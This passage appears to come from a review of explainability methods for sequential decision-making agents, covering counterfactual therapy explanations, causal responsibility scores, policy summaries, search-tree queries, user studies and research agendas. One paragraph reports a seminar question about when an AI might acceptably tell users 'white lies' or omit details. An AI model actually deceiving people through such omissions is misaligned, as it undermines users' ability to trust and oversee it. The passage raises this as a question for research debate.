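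With 20 steps, 11 possible actions and at most three changes, checking every sequence would mean considering about 1.16 million of them, each with many possible outcomes. The algorithm's work instead grows with the square of the number of states, multiplied by the numbers of actions, steps and changes. With five states, that product is only 16,500.

Those numbers match the data that Tsirtsis and colleagues used, which came from 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each person attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the therapist's choice of one of 11 themes for the session.

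For most patients, the best changes would have improved the outcome only slightly, which suggests that the therapists' choices were already close to the best available under the model. For 20% of patients, the average improvement with up to three changes was more than 3%, and in one case it was 9.5%. This patient had begun to get worse at step 10, and the suggested changes clustered at steps 10, 13 and 16. The algorithm's changes consistently replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring (examining and revising one's thoughts) with behavioural activation (becoming more active). A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard for people with severe symptoms.

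One favourable opinion is not much evidence. The data are also limited, with at most 1,460 sessions to estimate what follows each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme, or fewer than 27 per combination on average. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations depend crucially on the causal model, and that a study with the therapists themselves has yet to be done. The method explains how the outcome could have been better, but not why the therapist, or an agent in the same position, chose the themes.

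### Finding the facts that caused an action

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the causes of an agent's choice. They draw a graph of the calculation that produces a policy, in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of states, and those values determine the action. A simpler graph shows how a fixed policy's action depends on the facts that make up a state, such as location or battery level. Explanations based on these graphs can refer to facts about the state, rewards, probabilities or future states, whereas most earlier methods handled only one of these.

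Their algorithm MeanRESP tests whether a fact caused an action as follows:

1. Change the fact to each of its other possible values and check whether the policy chooses a different action.
2. If it never does, change one other fact as well, then two others, and so on. Skip any changes to the other facts that would alter the action by themselves.
3. Stop as soon as the action changes, and compute a *responsibility score*.

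The score is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{t\,(1+\beta)}$$

β is the number of other facts that had to change, and t is the number of combinations of values tried for them. For each combination, the algorithm works out the share of the tested fact's values that change the action, and σ is the sum of these shares.

Suppose the robot returns to its depot if its battery is low or its motor is hot. If only the battery is low, changing it to "charged" changes the action. One of the battery's two values does this, so the score is 0.5. If the battery is low and the motor is hot, changing either fact alone has no effect, so a method that changed one fact at a time would find no cause. MeanRESP also tries both values of the motor. With the motor cool, charging the battery changes the action, so σ is 0.5, t is 2 and β is 1. The battery and the motor each score 0.5/(2 × 2) = 0.125. The score is lower because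 either fact alone would have been enough to send the robot back.

Nashed and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that can break down before it reaches a goal. In one scenario, the robot turned left instead of heading straight for a goal worth 90. The time left before a breakdown scored highest (0.85), ahead of location (0.68) and type of ground (0.60), and the robot would indeed have broken down on the direct route. In another scenario, each repair earned a small reward. The robot could collect repair rewards over and over and would never visit one of the goals, so the reward for that goal stopped being a cause of its action. An engineer could take this as a sign that the reward was badly designed.

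These explanations can also rely on impossible inputs. In one scenario, the type of ground counted as a cause because the robot would have stopped for repairs if its square had been a repair site. But if the map is fixed, that square can never be a repair site.

### Choosing which moments to show

Explaining every action separately is impractical when an agent takes thousands of them. A *policy summary* instead shows people short clips of the agent at work, which requires some way to pick the clips. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced, picks states in which the choice of action matters most:

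$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The importance I(s) of a state is the difference in value between its best and worst actions. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), HIGHLIGHTS calculates the importance of each state as the agent runs in simulation. If a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary so far, it replaces that state, and the states and actions around it are included too. Because this can fill the summary with near-identical clips, a variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

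The formula depends heavily on the worst action. If the robot's options at a staircase have Q values of 10, 9 and −50, the importance is 60, although the real choice is between 10 and 9. At a junction with values of 10, 2 and 1, the importance is only 9. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead, which gives 1 for the staircase and 8 for the junction.

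A state with a large gap may still not be worth showing. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a small version of Pacman, where the formula rates states highly when food is right next to Pacman, because eating it is much better than moving away. A person would hardly need that choice explained. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the chosen clips as representative of the agent's best performance, and proposes further criteria so that people also see its limitations. Since Q is the agent's own estimate, the formula will rate a dangerous moment as unimportant if a badly trained agent doesn't recognise the danger.

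*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose which clips of an agent to watch. They pick from menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The system translates this description into a temporal logic formula and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. In Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. A viewer could ask for every clip in which it did so while the road ahead was free, then change the query to test a guess about the cause.

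### Asking a planner about its search tree

Recordings show only what the agent did. A planning agent's search tree also contains the futures it considered, but such trees can be too large to read easily, as in the StarCraft II studies. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that answers questions about the tree, so people don't have to read it themselves.

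The planner assigns passengers to vehicles in a public transport service. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures, mostly along the branches that look best. A dispatcher can ask three kinds of question by filling in a template, and the program translates each question into formulas and checks them against the search tree.

*Will the passenger be picked up on time?* The formula for this is

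$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}}\le t_p+t_a)$$

G is the "always" operator, and A extends it to every branch of the tree. The formula requires the estimated time (t_est) to stay within the requested pickup time (t_p) plus an allowed margin (t_a).

To explain why another vehicle wasn't chosen, the program first checks whether using it would break a fixed rule, such as the seat limit. If not, the program checks whether that vehicle would pick up or drop off the passenger late.

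Someone may ask what would happen with the other vehicle. The planner may have dropped that branch after only a few simulations, too few to support an answer, so the program continues the search from that point before it replies.

A single late pickup on one branch makes the formula false, so a yes-or-no answer would often be misleading. The program also records how many simulated states break the condition and by how much. In one example, it reported that the planner had simulated about 150 scenarios and that the passenger might be dropped off late in about 10% of cases, with an average delay of 23 minutes and a range of 19 to 27. It gave the vehicle's four other stops as the main reason.

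The answers come from the same tree the planner used, a considerable advantage over explanations that a separate model produces afterwards. However, the 10% may differ from the real probability of a delay, because it is a share of the states the search visited, and the search visits promising branches more often.

### Explaining a step by what it makes possible

Many agents have no search tree, and their actions may matter only much later. In the text adventure *Zork*, picking up a lamp early on earns no points, but the player needs it later to get through a dark place. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) introduces HEX-RL, an agent designed to explain steps like this one.

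As it plays, HEX-RL builds a list of facts about the world, such as "egg is in nest". Its *immediate* explanation of a step consists of the facts that had the highest attention weights when it chose the action. Its *temporal* explanation refers to later steps, which the system finds by analysing hundreds of recorded games and working backwards from the goal. It applies three filters:

- A statistical model looks for pairs of steps that go together in the recordings. If "take egg" always accompanies "open egg", then opening the egg becomes a candidate reason for taking it.
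- A language model trained on games that people played keeps only pairs in which a human player would be likely to take the later step.
- A final filter keeps steps that involve the same object or place, earn a reward, or have a very high or very low predicted value.

The temporal explanation was weakest in games where many paths led to the same result. A more basic problem is that it can be wrong about the agent's reasons. An agent that picked up every object it found would leave the same record of taking the egg and then opening it. The explanation would correctly describe what taking the egg made possible, but not why the agent took it.

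### What the user studies measured

Researchers tested several of these methods on people. The table lists the studies by the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanRESP | 189 | Rank seven explanations for each of three clips of a simulated car | Preferred to older methods that use the same kind of fact |
| Search-tree answers | 82 | Rate explanations of five routing decisions from 1 to 5 | Higher average ratings than a map or a picture of the tree |
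| HEX-RL, immediate | 40 | Choose between two explanations of the same step | Preferred to explanations made of highlighted words |
| HEX-RL, temporal | Not given in the main text | Rate immediate and temporal explanations from 1 to 5 | Significantly better on one question, about the agent's goal |
| Towers's temporal explanations | 100 | Identify which of four goals an agent had | Significantly more effective than two baselines |

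Only the last of these studies had correct answers to check against. The others measured what people liked or how well they thought they understood, not whether the explanations were faithful.

The MeanRESP study shows that people's preference for one explanation over another is hard to interpret. In one example, the explanation from an older method was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People may have preferred it because it contained more relevant information, whether or not they cared about causes. The type of fact also mattered a great deal, since explanations from an older method that used facts about the state ranked above the causal explanations that used rewards or probabilities.

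In the search-tree study, participants rated how understandable, satisfying and complete the explanations were, and how well they helped in judging the planner's reliability. They rated the method above both alternatives on all four measures in all five scenarios, but they didn't have to predict a delay or spot a bad assignment. About 60% of them also knew at least the basics of the search algorithm, while An and colleagues say dispatchers generally don't.

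The comparison of immediate and temporal explanations bears most directly on the value of explaining over time. People rated the temporal explanations higher when asked whether they could understand the sequence of actions in light of the agent's goal. On the remaining questions, such as how readable the explanation was and how much confidence it gave them, there was no significant difference. This suggests that the temporal explanations do what their designers intended, but a person's belief that they understand a sequence is weak evidence that they do. (In a further study, 30 people compared versions of the temporal explanation with different filters, and tended to prefer the version with all three.)

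A better test is to have people use what they have learned. Amir and Amir showed people summaries of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. People judged the agents' relative ability better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from baseline summaries, and more varied clips improved their judgement further. In a study of ASQ-IT, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in an agent's behaviour when they could search for clips than when they saw a fixed summary. They used the searches to test and reject their own guesses. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separately evaluates whether explanations help people predict an agent's actions and whether people find them satisfying.

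Towers's study went further and tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) explains that researchers can mark people's answers as right or wrong if they train several agents in the same game with different rewards, because they then know each agent's true goal. Towers used Ms Pac-Man, where the goals could differ in which sources of points they rewarded. People saw either one of his temporal explanations or one of the baselines, such as a picture of the important parts of the screen, and then chose which of four goals the agent had.

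Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a significant advantage over the baselines does not mean that people usually found the goal. The task also suits explanations based on expected rewards, because the rewards defined the goals. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that such a test cannot be used for an explanation that already fully describes the goal.

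The same paper considers testing whether people can identify an agent's sub-goals, the smaller aims on the way to its final one. This test would come closest to asking what the robot's detour was for. However, researchers can look up the reward an agent was trained on, but they know of no objective method for determining its true sub-goal, so they could not mark people's answers.

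## What has been proposed as the grand challenge

Researchers don't yet know how to establish an agent's true sub-goals, among other things, and several groups have listed open problems. *Interpretable machine learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets out ten grand challenges, the tenth of which is interpretable reinforcement learning. That challenge covers agents that learn from rewards, but not classifiers of heart-rate series or language models. The paper's guide to matching models with data does include time series as a kind of raw data, alongside images and medical records.

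### Interpretable reinforcement learning

For Rudin and colleagues, an interpretable model is one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They write the search for such a model as

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here f is a candidate model, zᵢ is a training example and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a more readable model. The designer can also add strict limits, such as a maximum size.

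For an agent, the reward it misses could replace the loss. Suppose the best possible reward is 100, a decision tree with 5 branches earns 95, and one with 50 branches earns 97. If the penalty is the number of branches and C is 0.1, the small tree's total is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 and the large tree's is 3 + 5 = 8, so the small tree is the better choice. If C is 0.01, the totals are 5.05 and 3.5, and the large tree is the better choice.

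Rudin and colleagues use a system that doses insulin for people with diabetes to show why agents are harder than classifiers. The state includes diet, exercise and weight, and the reward is positive when blood sugar is in a healthy range. A classifier receives all its training data at once, but this agent has to collect data by trying doses. Each dose also changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one, and feedback may arrive only after several actions. In 2022, Rudin and colleagues knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that performed well and made the agent's actions or intent transparent.

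They divide the challenge into three questions:

- Which constraints lead to a policy that is both accurate and interpretable? This includes whether an interpretable model's explanations can capture the long-term consequences of an action.
- When does an interpretable policy exist that performs as well as the black box? A quick test would save designers from searching for something that isn't there.
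- Can the state space be simplified? One project they cite computed a policy only at the points where doctors treat patients differently, instead of at every timestep, which left far fewer states and made planning faster.

One illustration is a small decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right, based on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. A plot of the tree's choices makes it easy to see that the policy treats left and right differently, even for a reader who did not suspect it. A score for one action would be unlikely to reveal this. But the tree does not show whether the asymmetry serves any purpose, and many reasonable policies for this task are asymmetric.

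Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable policies to post-hoc explanations because, in their experience with ordinary prediction, such explanations are often wrong or incomplete. They also argue that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but their own evidence comes from models that make single predictions. They leave open, in their second question, whether the trade-off exists for agents, and a rule-based method they discuss performed slightly worse than the neural networks it approximated.

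### A list of 28 problems without time

Two years later, the manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) listed 28 open problems in nine categories. None of the 28 is named after time or sequence, although the paper's table of earlier reviews includes two on time series and one on reinforcement learning.

Time comes up mainly in passing. Like Peter and colleagues, Longo and colleagues note that importance scores are harder to interpret on time series than on photographs, and suggest translating them into a more familiar form. They add that explanations based on human concepts exist mostly for classification and regression, and that reinforcement learning could benefit from them.

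The first of the 28 problems concerns generative and large language models, which are sequence models. But the difficulties Longo and colleagues describe are the models' size, neurons that represent several concepts at once, and the unpredictable effects of making models larger. A model that ignored word order could have the same difficulties.

The 19 authors may have omitted the subject because they underrated it, or because they saw time as something that makes other problems worse, such as evaluating explanations or making them robust, rather than as a separate problem. Either way, the manifesto is evidence against any claim that the whole field regards time and sequence as its grand challenge.

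### What the Dagstuhl seminar set out to explain

The fullest research programme came out of a Dagstuhl seminar in September 2024, which brought together 27 researchers, mostly from planning, reinforcement learning, robotics and cognitive science. Its five organisers, Baier, Keane and colleagues, recorded the discussions in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* and set out a taxonomy and a roadmap. In 2026 the same five drew on this material in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* to argue for a single field of research.

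The seminar report defines sequential decision-making as an agent making a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal or reward. Earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states can all influence each decision. The definition does not require a reward function. In the report's example, a doctor working through a series of automated diagnoses from different parts of a scan may need an explanation that covers all of them, without any mention of a "policy".

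It is less clear exactly which problems the definition covers. The reinforcement-learning group wanted to exclude problems in which the environment never changes. This would rule out choosing among slot machines with fixed odds, but not among machines whose odds drift, because the player has to track the changes. Both could count under the organisers' broader definition, since a player's earlier results affect the next choice even when the odds are fixed. The reinforcement-learning group expected its categories to be imperfect.

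Baier and colleagues list three objects that may need an explanation. For the delivery robot that drives past a parcel to reach its charger, they are:

- *The decisions.* Why did the robot leave the parcel, and what does it plan to do after charging?
- *The algorithm.* How does the robot compare plans, and why did it stop considering one of them?
- *The environment.* What does the robot's internal model predict about battery use, and where does the model differ from the real streets?

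The third object is easy to overlook. If the robot's map shows a closed road as open, a faithful account of its decision could be logical and still leave the operator puzzled about why the robot is stuck, because the operator needs to know that the map is wrong.

Researchers usually call an explanation *local* if it covers one decision and *global* if it covers the whole model. The reinforcement-learning group pointed out that a sequential explanation can be local or global in two respects: the number of states and the length of time it covers.

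| | Next action | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| **One state** | Why did the robot turn left at this junction? | What will this detour make possible in the afternoon? |
| **Many states** | What does the robot do at any junction when its battery is low? | How does it divide its days between deliveries and charging? |

Someone who asks for "a local explanation" could therefore mean either question in the top row.

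Another group at the seminar distinguished a *backward view*, which explains the present through past states and actions, from a *forward view*, which explains it through the states the agent anticipates. For example, the robot may need its charger because it took a hilly route that morning, which is a backward explanation, or because it has a long trip ahead, which is a forward one. Both can be true, and the group thought that combining the two views would be useful.

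The backward view raises the problem of *credit assignment*, which is how to divide responsibility for an outcome among the earlier steps. Agents face the same problem when they learn from delayed rewards. The forward view does not need an outcome, but it does need the agent to have some representation of the future that an explanation can use, such as a search tree or a set of expected rewards.

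### When an agent should explain itself

Most methods for agents give an explanation only when a person asks for one. The designer of a robot that works beside people all day also has to decide whether it should ever offer an explanation unprompted. A working group at the seminar treated this as a trade-off, because reading an explanation takes effort and too many would distract people from their work.

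The group proposed that an agent should consider explaining an action in advance at *critical decision points*, where the possible next states differ greatly. The action might be irreversible, such as driving somewhere the battery is too weak to return from, or its outcome might be very uncertain. For example, a plan that earns 0 or 24 with equal probability averages more than one that always earns 10, so an agent may be right to choose it. But an observer could reasonably want to know why it is taking the risk.

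An explanation can also help when the agent is unsure of the current state. In the group's example, a car could say that it would have acted differently if a cyclist had been approaching on the left. A passenger who can see a cyclist there would learn that the car has missed one. An explanation might also make the agent seem less arbitrary when it chooses between several equally good actions. But planning algorithms often break ties arbitrarily, so a faithful explanation would be that the choice was arbitrary, which people may not find satisfying.

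A different approach is to use data to learn when people want explanations. If drivers often take over from an automated car at a certain kind of junction, the car's behaviour there probably differs from what they expect. Relying on what people do is an advantage, but a driver may take over for other reasons, such as being in a hurry.

Deciding when to explain something that has already happened is hard. The obvious trigger is behaviour that surprises the user, but detecting surprise requires a model of what the user expected, which the group considered close to infeasible. Comparing the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour avoids the need for such a model but works in few situations. An agent in a small environment has probably settled on a fixed policy, so its behaviour rarely changes, while an agent in a large environment seldom returns to similar states, so there is little to compare.

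Surprising outcomes are easier to detect. The group suggested watching for a large difference between the value of one state and the next, where a state's value is the total reward the agent expects from then on. This would also set off false alarms. If the robot expects 10 for a trip and then completes it, the value falls from 10 to 0 although everything went to plan. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity that corrects for this by including the reward received:

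$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) and V(s′) are the values before and after the step. A successful trip gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and a breakdown gives 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. Even this quantity does not identify only improbable events, since a fair coin toss with a reward of 0 or 20 gives −10 or 10 every time. The group acknowledged that such triggers mostly lead to explanations of bad luck in the environment rather than of the agent's reasoning.

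Claudia Goldman's talk at the seminar provided some evidence on timing. More than 800 people took simulated rides in an automated car, with notifications about what the car would do next, why it chose one manoeuvre over another or the value it assigned to an action. The researchers tried three schedules for the notifications. Understanding and trust rose significantly among people over 60 who had experience with automated driving features and no initial distrust, though more trust is a good result only if the car is reliable.

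### Rather than what?

Even when a person does ask, the question is often incomplete. "Why did you open the door?" could mean "rather than leaving it closed" or "rather than opening the window". The unstated alternative is called the *foil*, and many algorithms need one to produce an explanation.

If someone asks the delivery robot "Why did you drive past the parcel?", the foil might be "rather than picking it up", and the answer would be about the battery. If the foil is "rather than taking the other street", the answer might be about traffic. An explanation of the wrong contrast could be faithful but useless to the person who asked.

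The working group considered four ways to fill the gap:

1. Assume the smallest change, such as leaving the door closed. Deciding which change is smallest can be difficult.
2. Offer a list of common foils, based on user studies or advice from experts. This suits a well-defined task such as driving better than the varied work of a household robot.
3. Group similar actions and take the foil from the same group. If a car moves into the right lane, moving into the left one is a reasonable guess. But actions can be hard to compare when some are as small as turning a wheel and others as large as changing a route.
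4. Learn from earlier questions, which requires more data as the number of states and tasks grows.

The group thought it fairly promising to combine the second option with a short exchange in which the person confirms the foil. This is also the easiest option to check, because the person can immediately reject a wrong guess.

A complete question may still have too many correct answers. Low battery, a hot motor, a long trip and a nearby charger might all be causes of the detour. Listing every cause could confuse the operator, while listing only one could mislead. The group considered user studies by far the best way to find out which causes to report.

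In discussing selective reporting, the seminar also asked when an AI might acceptably tell a white lie, one of its nine open questions. Sequential explanations can take a long time to communicate, so a harmless simplification could keep an agent from missing the moment to act. Participants noted that leaving something out can also count as lying. On that view, nearly every readable explanation of a long plan is partly a lie, and designers would have to decide which omissions are harmless.

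Other questions on the list concern the execution of a plan: how an agent should explain that it changed its plan halfway, how it should account for a side effect that its model did not include, and what to do if the user and the agent describe the task in different terms. The first question hardly arises for a classifier that gives a single answer, because it has no plan to change.

### A gym without a scoreboard

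Researchers at the seminar also proposed an "xAI gym" as a shared way to compare methods. It would supply standard environments, agents, explanation algorithms, situations that call for an explanation, and reference data with known answers. A researcher would choose one of each, add a purpose and an evaluation method, and receive a chart of the explanation's strengths and weaknesses. Others could add their own components.

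The proposal combines three kinds of evaluation. The first involves people directly, the second uses data or models of human behaviour, and the third measures properties such as speed without involving people. For studies with people, the group suggested *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

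Everyone in the group agreed that the gym must not become a scoreboard, where researchers compete for the highest number instead of trying to learn something, but they thought this would be hard to avoid. A chart with several axes probably helps because methods can rank differently on different measures, as with the time-series methods. But researchers can still report only the axis on which they do best.

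The reference data would be harder to supply than the environments, since nobody has a full record of a trained agent's reasons. A gym built mainly from handwritten agents would make explanations easier to mark, but it would favour methods that suit handwritten rules.

The seminar report also raises the possibility of using large language models instead of people in user studies, which are slow and expensive. Longo and colleagues similarly suggest using virtual participants. This seems most defensible for tasks with a correct answer, such as identifying an agent's goal from an explanation. Even then, a language model's success shows only that the explanation contains the necessary information, not that a busy operator would find it.

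### Three versions of the challenge

These proposals have similar names but different aims. One aim is to explain existing black boxes, another is to replace them with models that people can read, and a third is to help a person who works with an agent over time.

*Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the German AI company Aleph Alpha and the University of Duisburg-Essen, argues for explaining existing black boxes. It concerns agents whose strategies surpass those of human experts, such as OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. A match could last up to 80,000 turns, with up to 170,000 possible actions at each and no meaningful reward until the end. A decisive move in such a game may look like a mistake until its advantage appears much later.

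According to Andrulis and colleagues, an expert would need to see the future events that the agent's strategy anticipates and be able to ask what would happen under other conditions. They also want explanations to convey the risks and show how well the agent's model fits the situation. Someone who knows the field but not machine learning should be able to understand all of this.

Success would mean that the expert understands why a surprising strategy works. Predicting the agent's next move is a common test of explanations, but it measures this understanding poorly, because an explanation could be excellent without enabling anyone to predict a surprising move. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo's 37th move in a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished experts. A better test might be whether experts who receive explanations then play better than a comparison group that saw the same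 games without them. The comparison group is needed because players can also learn by watching. One of the world's best Dota 2 players said that people had largely copied OpenAI Five's style after watching it.

Rudin and colleagues' version of the challenge has the clearest standard of success. A readable policy should earn about as much reward as the best black box, and a person should be able to follow how it chooses actions. The reward requirement is easy to measure, and Hirota and colleagues' decision trees show that it can sometimes be met.

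Andrulis and colleagues doubt that a simplified model could preserve a superhuman strategy. If they are right, replacing the black box with one would discard the strategy the expert hoped to learn. Rudin and colleagues would reply that nobody should assume this before looking for a readable policy. The disagreement is factual and the answer probably differs between tasks, so their proposed test for whether such a policy exists would be valuable. Even a readable policy would leave part of the problem unsolved, because two robots with the same rules can charge for different reasons.

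In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) treat explanation as a conversation. They built a set of commands for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures, and tried them on the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough. After the program recommends a move, a player can ask why it recommended that move or why it did not recommend another. The player can also step through the search tree and repeat these questions at any later position.

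The program answers by cutting the tree down to a few likely futures and summarising the rest. In Breakthrough, for example, it compares how often each piece is captured in the simulations that follow two moves. To use the "why not" command, the player must name the other move, which supplies the missing foil. But Baier and Kaisers point out that even a question like "Why d3 instead of b3?" reveals little about what the player was thinking.

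They also want people to discuss a decision with the program before it commits to one, since neither may find the best move alone. Success in this version would mean that the person and the program make better decisions together than either could separately. Researchers can measure this without knowing the program's true reasons. Because the program's recommendations alone might account for the improvement, researchers would still need a comparison team in which the person receives recommendations but no explanations.

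Joint performance can also hide two failures that Longo and colleagues describe in medicine. A doctor may reject correct advice because its explanation is poor, or accept wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive. A conversation gives the doctor more chances to notice a mistake, but it also gives the system more chances to persuade her. Average results could improve even if the doctor became worse at spotting the system's errors.

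The versions of the challenge overlap in practice. Baier and Kaisers keep the full search algorithm instead of designing a simpler one, so they are also explaining an existing black box, and a person could also have a conversation about a readable policy. But the versions lead to different priorities. If an insulin pump doses a patient overnight, when nobody is there to ask questions, a policy that doctors can inspect beforehand seems more useful than a good conversation. The conversation matters most for a beginner who wants to learn Connect Four.

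### One field or several

In their overview, Baier and colleagues argue that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics should study the explanation of sequential decisions as one problem instead of separately. They claim that every method they reviewed could in principle apply in the other areas. They think researchers in each area choose what to work on mostly based on the information their systems have and what seems urgent to them.

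Their best example is *model reconciliation*, a planning method that explains a decision by correcting the user's misunderstanding of the task or the robot. If an operator wrongly believes that the robot can climb stairs, telling her that it can't may be enough to explain a detour. The same misunderstanding can arise with an agent that learned from rewards, but researchers have done very little to bring the method into reinforcement learning. Planning could in turn borrow from reinforcement learning, which has many methods for summarising behaviour, because planners still produce plans of hundreds or thousands of steps that are hard to communicate.

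These examples are a good argument for more exchange between the three areas. They do not test the stronger claim that every method could transfer, and the qualifier "in principle" makes that claim very loose. Baier and Kaisers had found that even tree search, itself a planning method, does not fit neatly into the usual categories of explainable planning, which separate explanations of the algorithm, the model and the plan. Two runs of the same search on the same problem can build different trees and recommend different moves, so explaining the model alone cannot fully explain the choice. The seminar report also acknowledges that each group may face challenges of its own.

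The overview reviews planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, so its claim does not cover language models or time-series models, such as a network that classifies heart-rate series. Many methods for explaining agents need something that such a network lacks, such as rewards to split up or a search tree to ask questions about. L\* needs a finite alphabet, which text has but raw heart rates do not. Longo and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation that has to suit every domain must leave out details that matter in one of them, such as traffic rules for a car or a patient's history for a doctor.

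The organisers could answer that single predictions are often part of a longer series of decisions. They observe that one can imagine any single decision as one action in a larger sequential problem. A risk score that a hospital updates every hour is an example, because doctors use it to choose treatments, which change the later readings. But a doctor still needs to know which readings raised the score at six o'clock, and she cannot learn that from an account of the treatment plan.

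Some ideas do cross these boundaries, such as the use of KL divergence as a score. The baseline of an importance score also serves much the same purpose as a foil. When Hardt and colleagues compared a patient's current readings with earlier ones, they were answering the question "Why is the risk high now, rather than what it was then?" A time-series researcher who chooses a baseline and a robotics researcher who guesses a foil are therefore working on versions of the same problem, although neither could use the other's software.

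Language-model agents make the division harder to maintain. An agent that books a journey makes a series of related decisions toward a goal, so it fits the organisers' definition. The model inside it also reads a long text and carries information forward from one word to the next. If the agent books the wrong date, it may have planned poorly, or the model may have failed to carry forward a date it read 5,000 words earlier. An engineer would need a method for explaining agents to find the step that went wrong, and a method for explaining language models to find what happened to the date.
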